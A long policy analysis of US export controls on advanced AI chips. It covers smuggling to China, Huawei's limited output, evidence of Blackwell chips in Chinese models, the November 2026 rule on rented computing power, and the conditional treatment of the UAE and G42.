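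Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stocks stated in these listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It used several kinds of evidence to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips during 2024. ChinaTalk estimated a total of about 450,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

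Two cases make up most of the allegations in Epoch's database. US prosecutors have accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace $510 million worth to China.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's records showed the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips equals about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the database's total. Nobody has established that these chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. The American and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*. Nvidia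 has said that the company's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia representatives inspected them.

Trade statistics also suggest that many chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), which analyses illicit trade, could trace only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Individual shipping records probably reveal a very small part of the smuggling.

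None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice that was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. The controls have therefore been much better at limiting China's total supply of advanced chips than at keeping them from any particular developer. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be a small fraction of what Nvidia expects to sell elsewhere, but a few thousand good chips can be enough to train a strong model.

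### Huawei's output and performance

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia makes more chips, and they are much more powerful.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of compared chips, at 4-bit precision (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
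| Transistors per square millimetre, on the best process in use | 113 million | 224 million |

Even the high end of Epoch's range puts Huawei's total at only about 6% of Nvidia's. Feith, who defends the controls, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which puts Huawei at 1–2% of American output in 2026.

Memory is the main bottleneck. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch thinks 750,000 use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Another 430,000 depend on old stocks from Samsung and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 depend on other smuggled supplies. Only about 240,000 would contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

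The performance gap depends on the task. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 does the inference work of about three Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's best chip of 2026, but the training work of eight to ten. Training requires more calculation, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one failure can delay the rest. By their estimate, 50,000 of the Huawei chips could complete the final training run of a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five.

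Chinese substitute chips are therefore too few to match American deployment, but they can now train a large model. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham judge the claim technically feasible, though nobody can verify it independently. Benchmarks place LongCat alongside Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below the leading models.

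### The hardware behind recent Chinese models

LongCat appears to be an exception. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training, the long first stage in which a large model learns from its data. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined disclosures for the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found that only one notable developer, Zhipu, reported using Huawei's chips. Many developers disclose nothing, so the audit cannot show how common the use of Huawei's chips is.

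DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, shows how ambiguous such claims can be. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, without saying which stage. In leaked remarks, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that these would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and refine its models, but that this doesn't establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

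A November 2026 study by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, offers more direct evidence. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and the way it divides this work depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, have 132 of these units, while the newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the initial numbers survive training almost unchanged, so a researcher can test which chip would have produced them.

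The group found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. It tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and every result matched the disclosure, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. For one version of DeepSeek's V4, a physical Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers the group checked, and an H100 could not reproduce them, Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports.

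This is strong evidence about the chip that initialised each model, but not about the rest of the training, because a developer could have switched systems after initialisation. The method also cannot show where the chips were, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that they had not established any breach of export controls. Soha says that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

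An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Neither official published technical evidence.

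If the study is right, the United States failed to deny its best chips to at least four Chinese developers. But access was uneven, since the newest models in the study from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still showed Hopper patterns.

### Lost sales, retaliation and self-sufficiency

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much the United States loses in sales, which is probably little at present. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the November 2026 rule would not affect its total revenue because other customers were waiting for its chips. IFP argues that every H200 made for China uses scarce manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. This argument holds only while supply is short. If demand elsewhere fell, Nvidia would want its Chinese customers back, but they might by then have moved to Huawei's chips and software.

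Critics worry most about that prospect. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

Beijing's behaviour counts against the idea that chip sales would slow China's efforts to develop its own chips. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials restricted purchases to protect domestic suppliers. CNA relays a report that they were willing to allow imports of fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. China also set up its first state chip fund in 2014, long before the export controls.

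Critics can answer that the controls made a long-standing ambition urgent and gave Chinese suppliers guaranteed customers. Shares in the memory maker CXMT, for example, rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and the company soon signed a $7 billion supply agreement with ByteDance. The decision to resume sales in 2026 cannot show what would have happened if the United States had never stopped them, because by then Chinese officials had good reason to expect another reversal.

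The argument as usually stated also leaves out retaliation. If Lutnick's account is correct, China's restrictions on rare earths helped get H20 sales resumed in 2025. After the November 2026 rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A great power has to weigh the damage that a rival with its own chokepoints can do in return, and may be unable to sustain a policy of exclusion.

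### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and the gap is the time between an American model reaching a given score and the first Chinese model matching it. In January 2026, Epoch put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

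An average over three years is a poor guide to the gap between the latest models. The index can cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may use a better one internally for months before releasing it. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use. And when progress speeds up, a seven-month gap means a larger difference in ability.

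Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show whether the controls worked. A seven-month gap is consistent with useless controls if Chinese developers would have been seven months behind anyway, and with effective controls if they would otherwise have caught up or taken the lead. Distillation and published research also narrow the gap, while American companies' larger budgets widen it. Much of the controls' effect may have come late, because Chinese developers could legally buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025.

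Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would perform with free access to chips, but they can be compared with developers in other countries. French and South Korean developers can normally import advanced chips without a licence, yet South Korea produced far fewer notable models than China in 2025. Access to chips is clearly not sufficient for success. But these countries differ from China in so many other ways that the comparison provides little evidence of how much the controls hold back Chinese developers.

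A comparison within China would be more informative. If developers with Blackwell chips pulled ahead of equally skilled and well-funded rivals that had only Hopper chips, this would suggest that the controls slow the developers they reach. Researchers would need to know how many chips each company used, which few companies disclose. They could also look for delays with a known cause. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's next model after R1 was late because the company had used Huawei chips. This is much more direct evidence that hardware delayed a developer than a benchmark score would be.

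Defenders of the controls say the evidence supports stricter enforcement. They argue that if Chinese developers got close to the frontier with smuggled and rented Blackwell chips, their success does not show that they can do without American hardware. Critics such as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reply that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design their models rather than whether they can build them.

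Both interpretations fit a gap of several months. But if the United States closes the remaining routes to Blackwell chips and Huawei's output stays at a few per cent of Nvidia's, the defenders should expect the gap to widen over the next few years. If the gap stays the same, their claim that large compute is necessary will be much harder to maintain.

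## Containment: limits on computing power in third countries

Chinese developers could no longer buy the best American chips, but they could still rent them from data centres in other countries. As demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers. To cut off this access, the United States had to set terms for countries that are not its rivals.

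The United States has tried two ways of limiting computing power in third countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much most countries could import. The rule BIS released in November 2026 limits the computing power Chinese companies can rent anywhere in the world and requires licences for chips going to countries where BIS thinks diversion is likely, but it sets no national quotas.

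### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS said it would judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. Exceptions to the licence requirement divided countries into three tiers.

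The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in it; Poland, for example, was in the second tier. Companies in the top tier could import chips without individual licences, but in some transactions they had to certify that they would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside the top tier. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) summarises the rule's timetable. A companion version adds that BIS wanted to see the certificate in advance if the chips totalled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

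Macau and the states under a US arms embargo, including China, formed the bottom tier and remained subject to a presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies. Buyers in the middle tier had three ways to get chips.

Small orders needed no licence. Kelley Drye puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders counted towards the national quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027.

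The third way was to get BIS's approval as a data-centre operator. A company from the top tier could use a single approval to build in many countries, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power within the top tier and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from the middle tier had to seek approval country by country, with a ceiling of about 320,000 H100s in each by the end of 2027.

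These approvals did not count against a country's quota. A cloud company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could therefore have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire quota. The quotas were tightest for local companies without an approval, and most new developers would have started without one.

BIS justified the rule mainly by the risk of theft and diversion. It argued that exporting an advanced model or the means to make one creates some risk even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country, and that the risk may be greatest at the frontier. It wanted the large clusters needed for frontier training to be in low-risk places. BIS also said that national security required the United States to keep its technological leadership. These reasons are compatible with CSIS's view that the quotas were meant to keep middle-tier countries a generation behind, because a country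 without a frontier cluster would have no frontier model to steal.

### Why Washington dropped the quotas

Most companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS said that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

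The Trump administration also wanted to make large deals with individual governments, which the quotas would have obstructed. The Emirati agreement, announced the same week, was expected to provide 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the quota allowed a country over three years. Approved operators could have supplied some of these chips, but only after meeting the framework's conditions.

BIS promised a replacement and took eighteen months to produce it. In the meantime, it left the old rule in the regulations but did not enforce it, and exporters were unsure which of the controls restated in the rule were still valid. One of these controls, dating from 2023, required a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS did not confirm that this requirement still applied until May 31, 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*,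 2026).

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Its central provision requires a licence to knowingly supply chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other embargoed states, and to their subsidiaries anywhere.

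The control applies wherever the data centre is, whether in Frankfurt, Tokyo or the Malaysian state of Johor. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between two buildings. According to Holland & Knight, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them work as a single pool.

Suppose a company in Johor buys 5,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and later leases 2,000 of them to a developer in Beijing. The purchase was lawful, but the lease brings the chips under the export control, so the company now needs a licence from BIS. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not remove the requirement, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for foreign products with a small American component.

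The limits also cover intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, if a Singaporean start-up rents the chips in its own name to train a model for a Chinese client, BIS counts this as access "for" the Chinese company. The firm says BIS also counts access by a customer that provides models to a Chinese company. Read literally, this could affect an independent developer in a third country that trains a model for its own purposes and then sells it to a Chinese company.

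Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's checks on its clients, including whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control any of them. National Law Review (2026) describes a refusal to provide this information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight go further, saying BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Under either interpretation, a cautious exporter will not ship to a data centre that keeps its customer list secret.

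Commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, are exempt. A Chinese company can therefore rent a large cluster abroad to rank videos if it files a report with BIS and uses that computing power for nothing else. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary business, but it may be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

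Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The first decisions on these applications should show whether Chinese developers can keep some of their rented capacity or will lose nearly all of it.

### What 12 million TPP can train

For a cluster at the threshold, the equivalent of about 758 H100s, the TPP formula gives the training speed directly. If a developer trains with 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of the chips' rated speed, then:

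12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

750,000 trillion × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

Training with 8-bit numbers would double the speed and cut the time to a little over five years. No developer would start such a run, since the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

The same calculation puts the two rules on a common scale.

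| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access for a Chinese company before a licence is needed (2026) | 12 million | 758 | 10.6 years |
| Small orders, per recipient per year (2025) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National quota, 2025 to 2027 (2025) | 790 million | 50,000 | 2 months |
| Approved middle-tier company, in one country (2025) | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

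BIS set the 2026 threshold far below what it would need just to stop frontier training runs. A Chinese developer would need about 514 million TPP to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, over 40 times the threshold. Even a run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Meituan used to train LongCat, would take about 13 months at the threshold. The rule therefore also targets the training of good models well behind the frontier. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, and a developer that serves millions of users can need more than 758 chips just to run its models.

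A low threshold also allows for future gains in training efficiency. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate CNAS reports, a developer at the threshold two years from now could take about 16 months to train a model that matches one trained today with 10²⁶ operations. BIS would probably have had to lower a more generous limit repeatedly.

The rule is weaker against a developer that rents many small clusters. Ten unconnected data centres could each provide just under 12 million TPP, for a total of about 7,500 H100s. The developer could not easily train one large model on them, because connecting them for that purpose would make them linked data centres. But it could use them to test designs, generate training data and answer users' questions, which together may take more compute than the final training run. BIS would have to compare records from several companies to find the total, because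 no single operator would see it.

It is also unclear whether BIS would combine the computing power that a data centre supplies to all its Chinese customers or count each customer separately. The rule's summary refers to computing power supplied to Chinese "companies", while its explanation refers to access for "an entity". If BIS combines them, eight customers renting 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold. If it counts them separately, a data centre could serve dozens of medium-sized Chinese developers without a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address both the threshold and the counting method in their comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

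### Licences for five countries, and limits on chip designers

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Exporters that use the exemption for recipients with American headquarters or parent companies must report each month what they shipped, how much and to whom. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

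BIS will judge each application by its effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the recipient country's export controls and that country's cooperation on enforcement. A developer in Jakarta can improve its security and choose its customers carefully, but it has little influence over how well Indonesian customs officers work with Washington.

A newcomer might try to avoid imported chips by designing its own and having TSMC make them. The November rule restricts this too. BIS presumes that advanced processors are data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and it has removed two ways of showing this for designers in the five countries and several other groups. If the manufacturer can't overturn the presumption, it needs a licence to deliver the chips anywhere in the world, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised.

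Designers can qualify as authorised only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that belongs to one of two groups of close American partners. Israel is in neither group, although it is a close military partner of the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that do not already have BIS approval. BIS says the change gives the US government oversight of companies that want to use advanced factories in third countries. This part of the rule applies even to designers that have never had a Chinese customer.

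### Who is contained

The 2025 quotas limited the newcomers' own computing power. An Indian company that cut every tie with China would still have been subject to the national limit unless it became an approved operator. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s come to about 65 million TPP, or 8% of India's quota, so the limit would not have mattered until Sarvam and a few Indian competitors tried to reach the frontier.

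The central provision of the 2026 rule targets China. It lets Indian, French or South Korean developers import as many chips as they can afford, and restricts only what they may do for Chinese clients. Far fewer countries need licences than under the 2025 design, and none has a quota. The rule contains Chinese developers by limiting the computing power they can rent in third countries.

The five-country provision is harder to classify. BIS says it is meant to prevent diversion of chips to China, and the licensing criteria are consistent with that aim. But a Malaysian developer with no Chinese connections still needs permission for every advanced chip. Renting computing power from an exempt American cloud company nearby may be quicker, but the developer would then depend on a foreign supplier for any attempt at frontier training.

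BIS finds it easier to investigate and punish a company based in the United States, which is an argument for the American exemption. But American nationality does not guarantee compliance, as the charges against employees of Supermicro show. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and would do so even if every Malaysian operator were honest.

BIS's licensing decisions will be better evidence of its aims than its stated reasons. If it readily approves large clusters for local developers with no Chinese customers, the containment of newcomers is mostly a side effect. If it approves small orders and delays large ones, it will have recreated something like the 2025 quotas without publishing them.

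### Can the United States license a rented service?

Export controls were designed for goods, software and technical knowledge that move from one place to another. Customers who rent computing power receive none of these. They send data to a machine and get the results back, while the chip stays where it is.

BIS used to accept that this put rented computing outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider did not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but WilmerHale still described it as a proposal when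 BIS issued the November rule. Because BIS had supported the bill, critics can reasonably question whether it had the authority to issue the rule without a new law.

BIS's best answer is that it licenses only the chips, not the computing service. American export law has long allowed controls based on what a buyer will do with an item, and it treats a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. BIS can therefore call it a transfer when the Johor company leases its H100s to the Beijing developer, even though the servers stay where they are.

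This argument is strong when an exporter is about to ship new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese developer, because BIS is attaching a condition to an ordinary export. It is weaker when a foreign company has owned the chips for years and only the customer renting them changes. If almost any new customer counts as a transfer, BIS has gained most of the power the bill would have given it.

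A court might never decide whether BIS has exceeded its powers. A data centre in Malaysia would probably gain little from winning such a case, since it will need new chips in two or three years and BIS has warned that operators without licences may "face future export restrictions". American chipmakers and cloud companies would be more likely to sue, but they too depend on BIS for other licences. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

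Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says, to the surprise of many lawyers, that this requirement always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

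On that reading, some of Southeast Asia's rental business was illegal from the start. National Law Review's article on the "new toaster" points out that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing power supplied as a service, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims "contestable". The objection is persuasive because BIS's own earlier advice gave companies good reason to think renting was allowed. The claims still give BIS leverage over data centres, which may accept strict conditions in future to avoid an investigation of past contracts.

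The US government seems to have been divided. BIS announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. A change of personnel could therefore quickly weaken enforcement, much as a change of president ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

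### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on November 18 to comply with the rule while he sought clarification from Washington. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support for companies.

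A week later, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effects. He said Western cloud companies dominate the country's large data centres and use them mainly for their own needs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. If so, the American exemption will protect much of the industry.

Malaysia has begun to enforce some American decisions itself. The United States blacklisted several companies in the region, including three that it described as Malaysian. Malaysia replied that only two were Malaysian, but promised to tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

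Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 17 that the government could help American officials check how companies use advanced chips, though Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such. In 2025, sales recorded in Singapore made up 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of its chips were used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the chips sold through Singapore go straight from the factory to another country. Wong expected Singapore to cope with losing some of this trade and was more concerned about local companies' access to chips. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler, the head of BIS, on the same day, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access.

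These statements show governments trying to become trusted customers. They are weak evidence of what those governments will do later, since a country negotiating for licences has strong reason to sound cooperative. Under the rule, states that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system, so they could lose much more than access to chips if they openly defied it.

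### The cost to partners and the risk of losing customers

Even in countries that need no licences, such as Germany, a data centre with no Chinese customers must now be able to show its chip supplier who its customers are and who owns them. The checks cover every customer, because an operator cannot tell whether it has crossed the threshold until it knows which customers are Chinese. Ownership can be difficult to trace through several holding companies, and some clients will object to a foreign exporter keeping records about them. Supporters of the rule can reply that a serious cloud company should already know who rents thousands of its chips, which is fair for large contracts but does not address the smaller ones.

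The economic damage appears modest so far. In its worst case, the bank CIMB estimated that Malaysia's growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower if data-centre operations were disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction were postponed. The estimate did not include the possibility that investors would permanently choose another country, which could matter more to a government that wants its own AI industry.

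Critics of containment also warn that it will drive customers to other suppliers. Chinese chipmakers are the obvious alternative, but Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's, so a Malaysian company that cannot get an American licence this winter would struggle to find a comparable cluster elsewhere. The warning will be more plausible if Huawei solves its memory shortage, and containment has given the five countries a reason to plan for that now.

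Chinese developers face the same shortage of alternatives, so the rule could hurt them even though it arrived late. Their rented clusters contain chips that China cannot make, and they cannot simply take the chips home. They could move to unlisted countries, but the 12 million TPP limit would still apply there. They could also use local companies to conceal their role, which would turn lawful rentals into another form of diversion for BIS to detect.

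The Bureau of Industry and Security had not announced any change to the rule's main terms by the beginning of December 2026. It had posted instructions for companies that want to use the recommender exemption, but warned in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* that the instructions could change. The February deadline for existing rental services will come before the new licences provide much evidence, and operators will have to decide by then whether their Chinese customers are worth a licence application.

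## Integration: admitting the Gulf states' developers on conditions

In July 2026 the United States dropped its licence requirement for advanced chips sent to G42, the company behind the Emirati data-centre campus. Four months later, exporters began to need a licence for every advanced chip they sent to a Malaysian company. American officials had worried that chips could reach China through either country. America's treatment of the Emirates is the best example so far of a great power admitting a newcomer on conditions, but under those conditions G42 could become either a frontier developer or a company that rents data centres to American developers.

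### From licence requirement to partner status

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip restrictions to countries including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to stop diversion to China, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). G42 was a particular worry because of its historic ties to China, ThePrint reports. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, which made it hard to treat G42 as an ordinary private customer.

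G42 made its first concessions over China. It promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The US government now had an American company with insight into G42's decisions, and that company was also an influential advocate for G42 in Washington.

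The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their AI agreement in May 2025. It provided for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre. Press reports said that a fifth of the expected 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. A year's supply would be about one-twelfth of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

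The chips arrived much more slowly than the announcement implied. BIS approved American companies first, including Microsoft and Oracle, and Smith said Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions". In November 2025 Microsoft said it had already brought chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the country, or roughly 6,800 H100s. Later that month the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, Nvidia's best chips at the time. G42's allowance was about a third of the yearly share the press had reported in May.

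The main cluster on the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the cluster's first 200 megawatts as expected to operate that year. That would be a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the whole campus.

On July 10, 2026, BIS improved the Emirates' formal status by removing the country from the groups for chemical and biological weapons concerns and for missile concerns, and adding it to Group A:5, alongside Britain and Japan. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the change to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

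Companies in A:5 countries can normally import advanced chips without a licence, but in the UAE, a new member of the group, BIS allows this only for approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these as Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

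Companies on the list get blanket clearance in place of case-by-case approval, as Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* says. The article is too generous in also taking this as proof that Washington no longer sees Emirati computing as a security risk. Most of the UAE's companies still need licences despite the country's A:5 status, so BIS trusts it only in part.

The November 2026 rule left these arrangements in place. Legal 500 reports that BIS will presume approval when unlisted buyers in the Emirates apply for a licence. Listed buyers must still obey the worldwide limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. CSIS's conversion implies a TPP of about 60,000 for each GB300, so G42 could reach that limit with 200 of them.

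| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced chips? | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No | No date set |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries in the Emirates | No | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| Other companies in the Emirates | Yes, with approval presumed | Depends on the licence |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Depends on the licence |

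### What each side gave

The United States' July rule goes beyond chips and lets the Emirati government buy some military goods, satellites and other sensitive items without individual licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that some purchases of American technology companies by Emirati government investors may also no longer need a mandatory filing with the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

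As part of the exchange, the Emirates pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the July rule that the Emirates had reaffirmed a more specific promise to match its own AI construction with investment in American data centres. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had described the same principle in November 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025): "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US."

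BIS gave other reasons too. It praised the Emirates' export-control system, noted that an American export-control officer works there, and cited the country's help during the American war against Iran. The Emirates had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, in January 2026. The conditions for admission were therefore much broader than the AI security measures that Heim and O'Keefe would have asked for. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much of this the Emirates did in exchange for chips. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that outsiders do not know "what are all the linkages" between the various agreements.

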